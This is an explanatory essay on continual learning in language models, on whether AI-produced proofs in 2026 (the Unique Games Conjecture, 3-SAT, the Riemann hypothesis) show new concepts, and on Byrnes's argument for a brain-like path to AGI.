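*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on series of tasks in which experience should help, and measured the gain from experience separately from what the models could already do. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), the tasks include database queries, strategic games and demand forecasting. The agents often read too much into what they had just observed, or failed to reuse what they had learned on an earlier task. Systems designed to manage memory did worse than agents that simply kept the earlier experience in the context window.

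That last result suggests that summarising loses information. If an agent's only record of a Saturday with a street festival outside is "Order 60 kilograms of rye", it can't tell that the summary leaves out the festival. A longer context window would reduce this problem by letting the agent keep the whole record for longer, but it would not help an agent that fails to see which part of the record applies.

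### Updating the weights without losing old skills

The obvious alternative is to train the model on its new experience. But a network stores many skills in the same weights, so training it on one can disrupt another. Suppose a model has three weights, each equal to 5. Its rye order is $w_1 + w_2$ and the number of staff-hours it schedules is $w_2 + w_3$, so both answers are 10, and both are right. Then demand rises and the right rye order becomes 14. Gradient descent on the rye question alone raises $w_1$ and $w_2$ equally until both are 7. The rye order is now correct, but the model schedules 12 staff-hours when the right number is still 10.

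When a network loses much of what it could do this way, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with new ones. If the training in the toy example includes the staffing question, the weights end up at about 7.7, 6.3 and 3.7, and both answers are right. But replay requires keeping the old data and training on it again.

Self-distillation can limit forgetting without using the old data. A copy of the model from before the update acts as a teacher, and the training program penalises the new version when its token probabilities move away from the teacher's. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains models on eight tasks one after another. Ordinary fine-tuning apparently lowered scores on earlier tasks by 11 to 17 points, depending on the setting. Self-distillation lowered them by only 1 to 1.3 points. The risk is that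 keeping a model close to its old predictions will also slow its learning when those predictions are wrong.

The model that edited its own weights without gradient descent did not build on its improvements from one session to the next. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's accuracy sometimes rose and never fell over eight consecutive sessions. But each session started from the original weights, and the model withdrew its edit in five of them. A smaller model of the same family, with 9 billion weights, submitted an edit that reduced its own accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

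### Turning a document into weights

Fine-tuning is also slow, but *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Japanese company Sakana AI, cut the time needed to put a document into a model's weights to under a second.

Their starting point is context distillation. One copy of the model answers questions $x$ with a document $c$ in its context window, and a second copy learns to give the same answers without the document. Training makes this quantity small:

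$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\,\|\,p_{\theta_c}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the second copy's probabilities are from the first's, and it is zero when they match. To save effort, one can leave each large weight matrix $W$ alone and add a small correction:

$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

This method is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. If $W$ is 4,000 by 4,000, it has 16 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ is 4,000 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,000, so the correction has only 64,000 weights.

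Ordinary context distillation requires generating questions about each document and then running gradient descent. Charakorn and colleagues instead trained a second network, a hypernetwork, on a very large number of documents. It reads a new document once and outputs $A$ and $B$ directly. On long documents that require combining several facts, the adapted model reached 86% of the score that the same model gets with the document in its context window. The update took 0.2 seconds. Ordinary distillation with 25 generated questions took nearly eight minutes and reached 75%. The base model had only about 2 billion weights, but *Internalizer* (2026) has since applied the idea to a model with 284 billion. With nothing in its context window, that model predicted the next token of unseen documents correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. The next step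 is to test whether this helps with real tasks.

The methods so far handle one document much better than years of work. Doc-to-LoRA splits a long text into chunks and stacks their corrections, so the rank grows by 8 with every chunk. A year of daily reports from the bakery, one chunk each, would produce a rank of 2,920. For the matrix above, the correction would have 23 million weights, more than the matrix it corrects. *Latent Merger* (2026) explores ways to combine such corrections within a fixed size. Charakorn and colleagues also suspect that their method assumes every later question will be about the stored document, which would be a problem for a bakery manager who has to answer questions about other things too.

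Context distillation also has a limit that matters for Byrnes's thought experiment. The teacher is the model itself with the document in view, so the second copy learns to answer only as well as the model already could while reading. If the model can't understand the linear algebra textbook in its context window, distillation will train the same misunderstanding into the weights. A system might get around this by distilling the chapter on vectors first, then reading the chapter on matrices with vectors already in its weights. Another commenter proposed a similar loop to Byrnes, who doubts that a closed loop of LLMs could get new concepts into its own weights but ended the exchange with "Time will tell!" Of all the methods here, this loop would test Byrnes's view most directly, and it would be easier to run on a textbook subject than on one nobody has invented.

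### Memory inside the network

Other researchers design networks with a part that keeps learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes two such designs from Google. Titans, first published in December 2024, has a small memory module next to a frozen core model, and the module changes its own weights whenever something surprising happens. Nested Learning, from November 2025, uses a hierarchy in which fast layers change immediately and slow layers hold steady to prevent forgetting. HOPE, a model built on Nested Learning, did better than standard transformers on several benchmarks.

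HOPE has at most 1.3 billion weights, and Google's tests measured how well it kept memories, not whether it could acquire new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the design probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less". Liu's standard for learning as people do is close to Byrnes's. The system would have to gather its own training data from new experience and work out what problem it was solving, but people still prepare the data for these models.

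A related method, test-time training (TTT), makes small weight updates while the model reads an input. One version, In-place TTT, resets the weights before the next input, so by design the updates don't accumulate.

### Eight methods on the same sequences

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a paper from July, compares eight of these methods by turning standard benchmarks into sequences. A model learns from one stage, then the next, and after each stage the researchers test it on all of them. To measure forgetting, let $a_k$ be the model's score on stage $k$ just after learning that stage, and $b_k$ its score on the same stage at the very end. With $K$ stages, the average change over all but the last is

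$$\frac{(b_1-a_1)+(b_2-a_2)+\dots+(b_{K-1}-a_{K-1})}{K-1}$$

If a model scores 80 on bread orders and 70 on invoices just after learning each task, and its scores fall to 60 on bread orders and 66 on invoices after it learns staff rotas, its average change is −12.

Three of the sequences test different kinds of change. One consists of unrelated tasks: using tools, answering questions about finance and answering questions about biology. Another uses monthly copies of Wikipedia, and the model must learn the facts that changed and retain the rest. In the last, the model reads companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, year by year, and must say whether each company's share price rose over the following month. The table shows four of the eight methods.

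| Method | Unrelated tasks | Changed facts | Share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt (GEPA) | Gained almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it while learning biology | Learned the most new facts, but got worse on unchanged ones | Got worse on later years |
| Fine-tuning with self-distillation (SDFT) | Finished at or above its starting level on all three | Score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 | Rose to about 62% on later years |
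| RL (GRPO) | Finished below its starting level on at least one | Gained 1.6 points on average, without a matching loss on unchanged facts | Got worse on past and later years |
| A small trained add-on for each stage (Cartridges) | Mostly flat or falling | Little change | Steady at 55% to 58% |

No method does well in all three columns. A bakery manager would face all three kinds of change: a new invoicing system, a flour price that went up on Monday, and customers gradually buying less white bread. Self-distillation fails, and on the Wikipedia facts it even damaged beliefs that should have stayed the same. RL needs a clear score, which share prices don't provide.

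These results come from one model with 8 billion weights that answered without reasoning first, so they are a poor guide to what a frontier laboratory could achieve. The share-price scores are also close to chance. The differences between the columns are more informative than the exact numbers, because they suggest that one update rule may not be enough.

A further test used chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, where each step depends on what the agent did before. Giving a 32-billion-weight model notes from earlier attempts raised its success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-weight model's rate from zero to 40% on the same chains, but only to 6.7% on ten-step chains. The smaller model had trained on a stronger agent's successful attempts, so its result is evidence about imitation and little evidence about learning from one's own mistakes.

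### Was the problem solved in 2026?

Patel wrote in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a "huge huge problem" and that nobody would solve it within the next few years. In August, Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that the problem was less difficult than it seemed. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, another prominent Anthropic researcher, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

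With less than four weeks of the year left, the answer depends on which kind of learning Douglas meant. Agents that keep notes are ordinary products, and Cursor's frequent weight updates are in commercial use too. But none of the systems described here shows open-ended growth of skill. On October 27, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described LLMs as "largely static" once deployed, and proposed a sleep phase in which a model would integrate new facts. This suggests that the field has not yet solved the problem satisfactorily.

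Companies may be able to do more than their released products show, though. A model that learned from every user would also learn from users who wanted to corrupt it. The computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out at Davos in January that pre-release safety tests might no longer be valid for a model that keeps changing. A laboratory with a working method would therefore have reasons to use it only on its own staff's work for a while. Patel's scepticism has held up better than Douglas's optimism so far, but his forecast covers several years, and the results to date are weak evidence about the remaining ones.

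The problem may also matter less than Patel thinks. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a special solution. He may be right about jobs in which a good contractor with good notes does nearly as well as an experienced employee. But the disappointing results with notes on *Continual Learning Bench* suggest that in many other jobs, notes aren't enough.

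### Which of these would be a new paradigm

Neither notes nor periodic fine-tuning, such as Cursor's, changes the LLM recipe. Doc-to-LoRA uses a network instead of gradient descent to produce each update. But developers train that network by gradient descent to copy what an LLM does with a document in its context, so Doc-to-LoRA adds to the recipe. *vSFT* (2026) uses adapters like Doc-to-LoRA's to let an agent update its weights repeatedly from a supervisor's spoken-style feedback. More of the learning then happens during deployment, but it still relies on abilities from pretraining.

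Titans and Nested Learning are nearer the boundary because they alter the timing of learning and add a new learning rule, but in their present form they are closer to LLMs with better memory than to a new paradigm. A system capable of open-ended growth by Byrnes's criteria would be a new paradigm even if it had begun as an LLM, because its own experience would have replaced human text as its main source of learning.

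A forecaster could test whether models learn on the job without knowing anything about their design. The forecaster could have two copies of a model work in different bakeries for a year, then swap them and give each the other's notes. Today's agents should perform about as well after the swap as before. If both copies did noticeably worse, and kept doing worse for months, they would have learned something on the job that the notes did not contain.

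## Do LLMs produce new concepts?

Most of what a bakery manager learns in a year is new only to that manager, but a researcher sometimes needs an idea that is new to everyone. Byrnes doubts that LLMs can supply many such ideas. He argues that they are very good at using concepts already in their pretraining data but bad at inventing new ones and then working with them. The data contain so many concepts that a model can do a great deal without needing new ones. Part of his evidence in March 2026 was that mathematicians did not seem to credit LLMs with any useful new conceptual frames.

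AI systems have since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and computer science. Whether that refutes Byrnes depends on what counts as a new concept.

### Combinations, constructions and frameworks

A new combination applies known tools to a problem where nobody had used them together before. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that nobody can use only a ruler and compass to construct a square with the same area as a given circle. He extended a method that Charles Hermite had applied to the number $e$ nine years earlier, and combined it with Euler's equation $e^{i\pi}=-1$, which was more than a century old.

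A new construction is an object or device that nobody had made before. Karl Weierstrass presented one in 1872, a curve that has no breaks but has no slope at any point. Many mathematicians had assumed no such curve could exist.

A new framework changes the questions that other people ask. Évariste Galois studied the symmetries among the solutions of equations to determine which equations can be solved by a formula. Chemists and particle physicists now routinely use group theory, which grew out of this work.

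Byrnes's phrase "conceptual frames" fits frameworks best, and his claim doesn't rule out combinations. But a result counts as a framework only once others have built on it, which can take years. Galois's main paper wasn't printed until 1846, 14 years after his death. No result from October 2026 could have met that standard by December, so the claim that LLMs have produced no frameworks can't be refuted for some years, whatever they produce. Constructions provide a quicker test of whether LLMs produce new concepts.

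### A new code for the Unique Games Conjecture

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 papers with solutions to open problems, all from one internal model. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, picked out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had posed more than twenty years earlier.

The conjecture is about equations such as $x_1 - x_2 = 3$, where only the remainder after division by a prime $p$ matters. If some choice of values satisfies every equation, finding it is easy, because a guess for $x_1$ determines the other values one after another, and there are only $p$ guesses to try. If only 99% of the equations can hold at once, this method can fail, because one bad equation early in the chain makes the values after it wrong. Khot conjectured that, for a large enough $p$, satisfying even 1% of the equations is then NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every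 problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If the conjecture is true, the standard approximation methods for many optimisation problems are the best that any fast algorithm can do, unless P equals NP.

Proofs of this type translate a problem already known to be hard into a system of equations. They need a code, which is a way of writing a message with enough redundancy that a reader can detect cheating by checking only a few places. For a message of $k$ bits, the Hadamard code lists whether the sum of each subset of the bits is odd or even, which takes $2^k$ entries. The "long code" lists the value of every possible yes-or-no function of the message, which takes $2^{2^k}$ entries. For a three-bit message, the Hadamard code has 8 entries and the long code has 256.

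The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. On the night of the release she texted him that the proof used "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", which was neither the long code nor its shorter relative. She also found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and its citations often irrelevant. By the end of October she had studied the proof with Khot and others and was giving talks on it. She described the innovation as "Hadamard with a noise test", and thought a couple of other ingredients were interesting in themselves, including a simple quadratic that behaves as if it were linear.

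Her later description makes the code sound less alien, since the Hadamard code is one of the oldest in the field. But she still calls this code a new construction, and few people know the literature better. She also had little reason to flatter the model, which had just settled the problem she had spent her career on. This is good evidence that an LLM can produce a useful new construction.

People posed the conjecture, proved partial results over two decades, and put the problem on OpenAI's list, but they did little to guide the model. Aaronson reports that the model spent an average of about three hours of heavy computing on each problem and solved roughly a tenth of the 4,000 or so that OpenAI tried.

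### Two results that are harder to grade

Three weeks later OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives $n$ true-or-false variables and a list of conditions on three variables each, and asks whether some setting satisfies them all. Trying all $2^n$ settings always works. The hypothesis held that every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed $c$ above zero. Aaronson puts the running time of the new algorithm at roughly

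$$\exp\!\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right)$$

The exponent is still enormous, but it becomes an ever smaller fraction of $n$ as $n$ grows, which the hypothesis had ruled out.

Computer scientists found this proof easier to absorb. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reported that researchers had posted simpler versions within days. Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found on October 16 with no human input. Since two companies' models reached the same result in the same month and people simplified it within a week, the necessary ideas were probably not far from known ones. This is only a hint, though, because people can also discover new concepts independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus.

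In November, an AI system from the start-up Physical Superintelligence, running on an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The mathematicians Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein had posted a proof in 2019 but withdrew it when a colleague found a flaw in one lemma, according to Aaronson's *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*. The AI system found its proof on the third day, and Aaronson wrote that month that human experts had gone through it and understood it. So people can understand at least some AI proofs, but a proof that experts absorb quickly could contain a simple new idea or none.

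### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how closely the prime numbers keep to their expected frequency. Let $\pi(x)$ be the number of primes up to $x$, and let $\mathrm{li}(x)$ be the standard estimate of that number. If the hypothesis is true, then for every $x$ from 2,657 upwards

$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

where the $\pi$ on the right is the ordinary 3.14. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 78,628. The error is 130, and the formula allows 550. Computers had checked such cases for decades, but nobody could show that the primes never stray further.

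On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. They released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that by the next day several checking programs had confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly and proves it.

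Alpöge guided this work far more than anyone guided the Unique Games proof. The argument descends from one by Sergei Stepanov, which proves an analogue of the hypothesis by counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov's trick is to build a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero several times over. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, counting repeats. If it vanishes $m$ times at each of $N$ solutions, then

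$$N \le \frac{D}{m}$$

If a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a zero repeated ten times at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. The repetition makes the bound strong. But mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

By Alpöge's account, he had a simpler setting in which two rather different ideas worked together, and he steered the work towards the corresponding setting for the real problem. There he and Claude looked to "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, for a substitute for repeated zeros. The ideas from the simpler setting led them to try chaining the lifts, with each lift replacing one repeat, and Claude suggested a chain of length $\sqrt{X}$ to handle primes up to $X$. For primes up to a million, that is a thousand lifts. Alpöge expects this detail to make mathematicians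 "fall out of their chairs". He also says Claude far outpaced him near the end, in a branch of the subject he had never mastered.

Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador thinks the chain of lifts so far looks like a new connection. He used Claude to sort the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof touched 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps crossed from one field to another, both the highest figures of the five. Zador compares the proof's method to Deep Blue, the chess computer that won by searching further than a person could.

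Zador's map can't settle the question because it assigns every step of the proof to an existing field. Even a wholly original idea would be placed in whichever field used the most similar words. Zador, who isn't a mathematician, also warns that the sorting was automatic. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, is more cautious and judges the proof too long and too rough for anyone to know yet whether it offers ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere.

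The proof's length might be evidence against new concepts, since a good concept usually makes an argument shorter. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts a written version at 60,000 pages. But Alpöge admitted that he had found big numbers funny and padded the proof on purpose, and he bets that most of it is unnecessary. Mathematicians will be able to say much more about its ideas once somebody writes a short version.

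The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a text is not a proof if it gives people no insight. This argument about what mathematics is for doesn't settle Byrnes's claim about what LLMs can invent, because a model could invent a concept that people take years to understand.

There are already signs that others are building on AI-made ideas. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's timeline begins with a determinant argument from OpenAI's October 6 release. The timeline ends on November 16, so a human mathematician and one company's model took up an argument by another company's model and finished within six weeks. An AI had also proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October, a weaker statement that limits the error to about $x^\theta$ for some fixed $\theta$ below 1. Quanta Magazine's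 *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts unpacked that proof and that one mathematician called the implications "staggering". If number theorists are still using these arguments in ten years, there will be a good case for calling the arguments a framework.

### Old tools, used well

Many of the year's other results fit Byrnes's description better. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the tools were already known, although their use on this problem was apparently new. Several experts added that a proof of the conjecture would have been much richer than a counterexample, because such proofs usually need new insights that carry over to other problems.

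The model's main trick was to move to richer and richer number systems while keeping the scale within each one fixed. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Will Sawin writes that it had not been obvious to any human why this switch would work. The number theorist Arul Shankar, quoted in Physics World, went further and said that the models can have "original ingenious ideas". Shankar and the sceptics largely agree that the model found a clever combination, but they differ over how much credit a combination deserves.

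Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, was blunter that summer: "Astra isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures" (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge). He has no motive to understate the model's abilities. His point about conjectures also applies to the October release, since people supplied all of its problems.

The search for elliptic curves of high rank shows AI making progress with an old method. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as $y^2=x^3-2$. From the solution $x=3$, $y=5$, a standard geometric procedure produces another, $x=129/100$, $y=383/1000$, and then as many more as one likes. The rank is the number of independent starting solutions needed to generate all of such an infinite supply. Quanta Magazine's November report, *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, describes how AI-assisted searches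 raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Finding another record curve won't settle that question, and answering it may well require a new idea.

A problem's fame is a poor guide to how new its solution is. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. He expects LLMs to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. Models can also try more approaches than people, and try them for longer.

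Other evidence makes it hard to argue that LLMs only recombine. In August a research version of Claude made progress on the distribution of primes, and James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". AI also led to the discovery of an object that could not exist according to an influential 1996 paper. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians now think the paper was wrong and expect to generalise the object. This discovery is like opening with Market in the card game described earlier, when every guide recommends Gold.

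Claims about what models can't do in mathematics have also held up poorly. Early in the year the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that in algebraic geometry and number theory "the models are just not that good". The Riemann hypothesis is a number theory problem, and a week before it was solved, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035.

Byrnes's claim was a reasonable summary in March. By December it was too strong as a claim about constructions, given what Moshkovitz and Maynard have said, though it may still be right about frameworks.

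### Asking a model to rediscover the past

A researcher could train a model only on texts written before some discovery and test whether it makes the discovery itself. This could be a quicker way to answer the question about frameworks, because we already know which old ones turned out to matter. The experiment would be like Byrnes's linear algebra experiment, but with the training data filtered by date instead of subject.

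Suppose the training data stops at 1900 and the target is special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. The data would include Maxwell's equations and the 1887 Michelson-Morley experiment, which failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. The researcher would ask the model to explain that result. If the model answered that measuring rods shrink as they move through the ether, it would only be repeating a suggestion already in print. The answer would count as a rediscovery only if it included the claim that observers moving relative to each other can disagree about whether two distant events are simultaneous.

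The practical problems are serious. A scanned book from 1890 may have a preface from 1920, which could expose the model to later ideas. Far less text survives from before 1900 than the trillions of tokens developers use today, so the model would be weak for reasons unrelated to its ability to invent. Any RL would need problems and graders from the same period, or modern ideas would leak in through the scores. Asking about a particular puzzle would also give the model a hint, since a physicist in 1900 had no way of knowing which of dozens of puzzles was the important one.

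A success would be much more informative than a failure, because nearly every physicist alive in 1900 also failed to discover relativity. Open problems avoid the leaks altogether, because the training data can't contain an answer that nobody knows yet. The results of autumn 2026 are therefore cleaner evidence about combinations and constructions than a historical model could give, and a historical test would be worth running mainly for frameworks.

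### When nobody can check the answer

OpenAI calls mathematics a particularly clear testbed because the problems are precise and people can check the proofs. It also stresses that the Erdős result came from a general-purpose model, not one trained specifically for mathematics. This suggests that the ability to find new ideas is not confined to one subject. But even a model that produces good ideas in every subject might be useful mainly where people can tell the good ideas from the bad.

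Say that a fraction $p$ of a model's ideas are good, and that a judge accepts all of these but also accepts a fraction $f$ of the bad ones. The share of accepted ideas that are good is then

$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}$$

For a proof in Lean, $f$ is practically zero, so every accepted idea is good even if the model is usually wrong. Suppose instead that the model proposes 4,000 new ways to run a bakery, a tenth of which would work, and the owner approves all the good ideas and one in ten of the bad ones. She ends up with 400 good ideas and 360 bad ones. If only one in a hundred would work, she ends up with 40 good ideas and 396 bad ones, and she would probably do better to ignore the model.

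Checking also helps a model come up with the idea in the first place. RL needs scores, and a long proof consists of smaller results that a computer can confirm before anyone builds on them. A new way of organising a firm or treating a disease rarely has steps that a computer can check in this way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test" (quoted by Mowshowitz). Williams raises the possibility that such models will still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right. The mathematical results are weak evidence about whether LLMs produce new concepts in management or politics, where they might be having excellent ideas that nobody has recognised or no excellent ideas at all.

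OpenAI's model needed about 12,000 hours of computing for its 4,000 problems, and many computers can share that work. If testing an idea for a bakery takes three months, one bakery would need a thousand years to test 4,000 ideas. A chain with a thousand shops could test them in a year, though it would have to separate the effect of each idea from the differences between the shops.

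## The case for a brain-like paradigm

A bakery owner tries perhaps a dozen ideas a year in one shop, not 4,000, and with luck she gets better at choosing the next one. Her brain must do this with some algorithm other than the one that produces LLMs. Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies brain algorithms and AI safety at the non-profit Astera Institute, expects somebody to work out that algorithm eventually and run it on ordinary chips.

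His argument in *Foom & Doom 1* has four premises:

1. Human brains found companies and invent sciences without outside help, so some algorithm can do these things.
2. The brain's design fits in a small genome, so the algorithm can't be very complicated.
3. The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, supplies most of human intelligence, and it runs more or less the same learning algorithm everywhere.
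4. Nobody yet knows what that algorithm is.

Byrnes concludes that a recipe simpler and far more powerful than the LLM's has yet to be discovered, and he calls it a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". But his premises don't rule out LLMs. The first shows that some algorithm can build a company, but an LLM might do it too. Byrnes doesn't argue in the essay for his view that an LLM never will, though his argument about imitation, discussed earlier, partly supports it. A reader could accept all four premises and conclude only that there are two ways to get to AGI.

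### What "brain-like" means

Byrnes uses "brain-like AGI" to mean a system that does model-based reinforcement learning for as long as it runs. "Model-based" means it learns a world model and plans with it. The system doesn't have to simulate neurons.

Suppose the bakery owner is deciding which day to order flour. Her world model predicts what would follow from each choice, and her planner compares the predictions. To do so it needs a value function, which is a learned estimate of how good a situation is in the long run. A standard rule called temporal-difference learning corrects that estimate after each experience:

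$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big]$$

Here $s$ is the old situation, $s'$ the new one and $r$ the reward received in between. The number $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Say she valued ordering on Thursday at 2. The flour comes late, a morning of angry customers gives a reward of −3, and she ends up in a situation she values at 4. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the bracket is −3 + 3.6 − 2 = −1.4, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the value of ordering on Thursday falls to 1.3. Her world model also changes and now predicts that this supplier will be late.

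A person's rewards come from innate drives such as hunger, pain, curiosity and the wish for other people's approval, and programmers would have to write the equivalent for a brain-like AI.

LLM developers also use RL, and temporal-difference learning is decades old. A brain-like system would differ mainly in that it would start from random weights and would not copy human text. A person who hears something she doesn't understand says "huh?" and tries to find out what it means, rather than simply repeating it. Byrnes also mentions Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created although nobody around them used a grammatical language they could learn. He predicts that an LLM trained on no grammatical text would never produce grammar. One reader replied with a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, in which simple agents started from random weights and developed a small language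 of their own. But those agents were learning to earn a shared reward in a simulated world, which is closer to the approach Byrnes describes than to pretraining.

### How an AI learns to run a restaurant

Byrnes describes three views of how AI will gain a new skill. Economists expect people to do the development work that fits AI to each new task. Researchers who focus on LLMs expect other AIs to take over that work. Byrnes thinks nobody will need to do it. He points out that there are eight billion copies of roughly one brain design, and if one of them wants to take up industrial design, "it can just figure it out".

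His example is running a restaurant. Someone who expects LLMs to lead to AGI would plan to fine-tune a model on emails and files from many successful restaurateurs, or have it practise in a simulated restaurant. Human restaurant owners learn the job without either kind of training.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, answered that the last two views barely differ. He argued that people also have to go to school or work out how to learn a skill, and that if AIs can design their own training quickly and cheaply, it hardly matters whether we call the process development or learning. Byrnes agreed that it wouldn't matter in that case, but he doubts the assumption because gathering the data is often slow or expensive, and sometimes the data don't exist.

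So the two views differ most on the tasks that worry Reed, those with no records to imitate and no good simulation. Greenblatt's reply seems good enough for a restaurant, because plenty of restaurants keep records, but it is less convincing for a kind of business that nobody has run before.

### How much a small genome proves

The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each carries two bits, and the whole genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, which is about 16,000 for every bit in the genome. The genome therefore can't specify each connection separately. It has to encode a way of growing a network that then learns. One reader guessed that the part of the genome that codes for the brain is about a megabyte.

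Byrnes adds that not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people, with no change to their design, went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, which have little to do with life on the savannah.

This is a good argument that the algorithm has a short description, but a poor guide to how long people will take to find it. Greenblatt notes that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, even though developing one took many years of research. He also thinks the brain looks much more complicated than an LLM. Another commenter observed that the genome has ample room for, say, 20 separate innovations, each hard to work out. Evolution improves things in small steps, so each innovation was probably useful before the next arrived. Researchers who rediscovered them one at a time might then get steadily better systems, with no sudden leap.

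A third commenter doubted this, arguing that although engineers developed the steam engine step by step, someone who copies a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes replied that a partial copy of the brain's algorithm would do nothing that LLMs can't already do, so nobody would be impressed until it was almost complete. That may be right, but it only describes the end of the search, and the search could still take decades.

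### Is the cortex the right place to look?

The human cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. *The Cerebral Cortex* infers from the similarity of these circuits that areas involved in decisions probably perform the same basic computation as areas involved in seeing. In people blind from birth, the part of the cortex that normally handles vision takes on other work, such as reading Braille, which suggests that its algorithm isn't specific to sight.

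Neuroscientists disagree about how far the uniformity goes. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (Beren Millidge, 2022) describes the brain as 10 to 15 large specialised models with very fast connections between them, surrounded by a thin layer of built-in functions that set goals and handle inputs and outputs. These models could still share a single learning algorithm, since the same training program can produce a chess network or a speech network depending on the data. It is unclear how much of the specialisation comes from the data and how much is innate.

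Another possibility is that the important part of the brain lies outside the cortex. Millidge puts 70 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head. But nearly all of those are tiny cells with about five synapses each, so he estimates that the cerebellum has the equivalent of 0.5 to 1 trillion weights, compared with about 16 trillion for the cortex. Byrnes thinks the cerebellum mostly makes up for the slowness of nerve signals, a problem that computer chips don't have.

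A commenter who had modelled the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help to select actions, made a more serious objection. The commenter argued that the cortex seems to do roughly what a transformer does, building a huge predictive model of the world. LLMs have nothing like the structures beneath the cortex, so the commenter thought those structures were the more likely source of the difference between brains and LLMs, and that AGI may turn out to be an LLM with some extra parts attached. Byrnes has argued in reply to a similar suggestion that the brain's other components are either irrelevant to LLMs or tricks that developers already know, such as temporal-difference learning.

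However, knowing about a component isn't the same as having a good version of it. Programmers would have to write the innate drives from scratch, and nobody has a list of the ones that make a child curious. If the commenter is right, the next big advance will look like an LLM with better rewards. Byrnes introduces *My computational framework for the brain* as an attempt to describe his framework rather than prove it, and the evidence about the cortex doesn't seem strong enough to settle the question.

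### Has machine learning already found it?

According to Byrnes, neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. A correct and complete theory would let somebody write a program that could see, reason and found companies, but the simulations so far are only toy models.

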